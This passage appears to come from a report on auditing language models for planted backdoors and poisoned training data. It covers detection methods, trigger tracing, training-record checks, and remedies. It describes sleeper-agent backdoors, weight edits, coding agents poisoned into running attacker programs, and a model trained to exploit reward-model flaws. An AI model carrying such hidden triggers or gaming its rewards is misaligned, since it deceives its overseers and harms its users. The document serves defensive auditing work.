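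They first give both models the same text from each of 141 tasks and compare the probabilities for the next token. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the difference is

D = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

where KL(p‖m) is the average of log(p/m), weighted by p. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5, D is about 0.10. It is zero if the models agree.

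Ordinary fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so a large difference is not evidence of poisoning. The researchers therefore take the three tasks with the largest average differences and have each model write 90 responses per task. They flag the fine-tuned model if a word or phrase appears in at least 60 percent of its responses to a task and in none of the original model's.

The main test used 108 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 to 50 planted ones. In 53 of these models, the planted content appeared in at least 60 percent of responses to the target task. The method identified the right task for 45 of the 53, and for 11 of the 55 models in which the attack was weaker. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because the phrase "make sure" recurred in that model's summaries of dialogues. With only 30 clean models, the true false-positive rate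 could be as high as about 17 percent.

At the measured rates, if one downloaded model in 100 contained a successful attack of this kind, about one flag in five would be correct. Testing is fast enough to make this useful, since generating 90 responses for one task took 2.3 minutes on one chip.

When the team skipped the first step and checked all 141 tasks for recurring phrases, the method flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. An auditor also has to guess which kinds of task to include. When the team left out the target task, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

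The method returns suspicious words or phrases, such as "guatemala" or "the next year is 1997", which an auditor can look up in the training data.

### From a trigger to its documents

An auditor with an index of the corpus can look up a recovered phrase in seconds. In the cooking assistant example, suppose "marmalade lighthouse" occurs in 290 documents. Forty discuss a café of that name and the other 250 contain limericks. The auditor would read the 250, list their websites and crawl dates, and check what else they have in common. If they came from 12 websites that first appeared in the same month, the auditor should retrieve the rest of the corpus's documents from those sites, because the same person may have planted text for a second trigger. Data attribution can help find related documents that don't contain the phrase.

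The search can also help distinguish a planted trigger from a jailbreak. A planted phrase will usually occur many times in the corpus, whereas the strings that gradient methods produce are often meaningless and so unlikely to occur there.

A common trigger word is much harder to trace. One of the ToxScreen triggers is an everyday abbreviation of "please". If such a word appears in one document in 10,000, a search of the imaginary corpus returns a million documents. The auditor would have to search for the word together with something else, such as the wording of the hidden response.

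If the search finds nothing, the planted examples may be in the post-training data, as they were for all the ToxScreen models and those of Sun and colleagues. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) can cause a coding agent to run an attacker's program. An auditor who receives a checkpoint from another company may never see the data it was trained on.

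A backdoor may also come from direct edits to the model's weights, with no planted documents. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. Searching the corpus would not reveal the cause of such a backdoor, but Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can detect the unusual edits in the weights.

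### Verifying the training record

A corpus search is informative only if the developer trained the model on that corpus. A dishonest employee could give the auditor clean data and train on something else. Banerjee, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that planted examples can compromise a model without leaving obvious traces in it, which is a good reason to keep records during training.

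Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose a way to check such records, called Proof-of-Training-Steps. A training step is one update of the model's weights from one batch of data. The check works as follows:

1. The trainer reports the weights before and after the step, the batch of data in its exact order, and the settings, including the random seed and the hardware.
2. The auditor loads the earlier weights, freezes most of the model and repeats the step for the last layer or last few layers only.
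3. The auditor measures the distance between the two versions of those layers and rejects the step if it exceeds a threshold.

Two honest runs can differ slightly because of rounding and other randomness, so the auditor sets the threshold by repeating honest steps and measuring how much the results vary. Checking only the last layers is faster, and for one model it took about a third as long as the training step.

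Seddik and colleagues tested this while fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The trainer reported a clean batch but used one in which at least 10 percent of the examples were poisoned. In three of the models, this made the distance noticeably larger than in an honest run, even when the auditor checked only the last layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, the difference became clear only when half the batch was poisoned, though checking a few more layers helped. When the trainer secretly added three poisoned steps, the distance was more than three times as large as for one poisoned step. The researchers report these distances but not a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so the method's accuracy is unknown.

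An auditor could check random steps of a pre-training run. Suppose each step used 4,000 documents, so that the imaginary corpus took 2.5 million steps, and an employee secretly replaced one document in each of 250 steps. Checking a random 1 percent of the steps would take about 0.3 percent of the training time and give the auditor a 92 percent chance of checking at least one of those 250. But the smallest share replaced in the experiments was 400 times larger than one document in 4,000, so the auditor might not notice the replacement even in a step they checked. The auditor must also use the same hardware as the trainer, and nobody has tested the method on pre-training.

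Most importantly, this method checks whether the trainer used the declared data, not whether that data is safe. If an outsider planted backdoor documents on the web and an honest developer trained on them, the model would pass every step.

Hashes are a simpler safeguard. A developer can record a hash of each document when it enters the corpus and compute it again before training. If the two differ, the document has changed. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 10 billion documents take up 320 gigabytes, less than 1 percent as much as the text. If a dataset consists of links to images, publishing a hash of each image lets users reject any that have changed since the dataset's creators collected them. This would protect against an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its images, but it would also reject images that the owner had only resized.

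A recorded hash is useful only if somebody checks it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers disclosed in four major coding agents in September 2026. The agents used a hash to request a particular reviewed version of a plugin, but never verified that the code they received matched it. The same mistake is possible with training data if a team requests a dataset version by its hash and doesn't check the files it receives.

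Hashes also can't show whether a document was harmless when the developer first collected it. Provenance can help, so the developer should also record each document's web address, its crawl date and every filter or rewriting step it went through. An auditor who has found one planted document can use these records to find others from the same source.

### An audit with and without the training data

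*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gives some idea of how much access to the data helps. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Reward models are programs that score answers during reinforcement learning, and their scores can differ from what users want. The model trained first on synthetic documents describing flaws in reward models, then on examples that exploited some of those flaws. It learned to exploit others too, including ones its training had never rewarded.

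Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, examining the model's internal representations and trying to provoke revealing answers.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the data, because the three successful teams also had the weights. It also involves only four teams, so if access made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The data was also unusually revealing. The synthetic documents described the flaws openly, which made them much easier to find than 250 inconspicuous documents among 10 billion. A better test would give some teams only the data and others only the weights, with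 several teams in each group.

### What to do after finding planted data

Deleting the planted documents and retraining the model is the most reliable remedy if the auditor has found enough of them. It made most of the attacks fail in the image-caption experiments by Huang and colleagues. It is also the most expensive, since the developer may have to repeat the whole training run.

A developer who has saved checkpoints and recorded the order of the data can restart from just before the first planted document. How much training this saves depends on where the documents are. If 250 are scattered at random through training, the first appears on average after 0.4 percent of the run, so the developer has to repeat almost everything. If they all come from a source used only in the last 10 percent, the developer has to repeat only that part and the post-training.

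Continuing to train the model on clean data takes much less compute, but may not work. It hardly weakened the file-path backdoor in the largest agents that Hu and colleagues trained.

A developer who knows the trigger can also train the model to behave normally when the trigger is present. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated their language-switching backdoor this way. The developer should also test variants, because partial triggers and related phrases can set off the same behaviour. In the earlier sleeper-agent experiments, training against the bad behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise their exact trigger better, so the behaviour remained but was harder to find. A good result on the trigger used in training is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

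Removing parts of the model has given mixed results. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the average success rate of backdoors that suppressed refusals fell from about 21 percent to 10 percent. But the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which is too great a loss for most products. For backdoors that made a model write negatively, removing 90 percent of the model raised the success rate from 46 percent to between 61 and 81 percent, while the exam score fell to the level of guessing. Some of that rise may have come from the judge classifying a broken model's output as negative.

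A developer who can't remove the backdoor can limit the harm by restricting the model's actions. If the hidden behaviour is to download and run a program, the developer can block downloads from unapproved addresses, run the agent on an isolated machine or require a person to approve each command. Trent recommends treating coding agents as untrusted code, since they run with the privileges of the programmer using them. These restrictions also help against undiscovered backdoors, but they make the agent slower or less useful. They don't stop hidden behaviour that consists only of words, such as favouring one brand.

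A company that only downloaded the model usually has fewer choices. Microsoft's scanner doesn't repair models, and according to AI News, the main option for a flagged model is to discard it.

Microsoft recently advised treating models much like other software from outside suppliers, which gave TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* its title. Microsoft also recommends using its scanner together with a secure development process, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Given Minnich and colleagues' warning about checkpoints, a developer who finds planted data should delete the dataset and also find every checkpoint trained on it and every later model that started from one, because copies may still be in use.

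### What an audit report should state

A useful audit report gives enough detail for readers to judge what the audit could have missed. If the auditor writes only "no backdoor found", readers can't tell whether the audit covered the whole corpus or a few hundred documents. The table shows what a useful report might contain for the imaginary corpus.

| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Data examined | 9.7 of 10 billion pre-training documents; no post-training data |
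| Evidence that it is the right data | Hashes matched for all files; nobody repeated any training steps |
| Reading | 38,000 random documents, none with weapons instructions; up to 790,000 such documents could remain |
| Phrase search | 412 exact phrases, listed in an appendix; no misspellings |
| Detector for planted text | Recall of 60% on 500 harmless test documents added to a copy of the corpus; false-positive rate of 1% |
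| Trigger search | 24,000 single tokens; no longer phrases |
| Not searched | Images, and text in languages other than English |

Error rates are meaningful only together with the tests they came from. Sun and colleagues' method found 45 of 53 successful attacks, or 85 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 73 to 92 percent. If an auditor believes beforehand that a model has a 1 percent chance of containing such an attack, a passing result lowers that chance to about 0.16 percent. This applies only to attacks like those in the test, on tasks in the auditor's list. Passing is almost no evidence about a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase, so the auditor should report that as a risk the method did not cover.

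The report should also explain how the auditor chose the detector's threshold, how many flagged documents people read and what they decided about each. If the developer refused access to some of the data, the report should list what was withheld and the reason given, because an attacker with inside help could have planted examples in that data.
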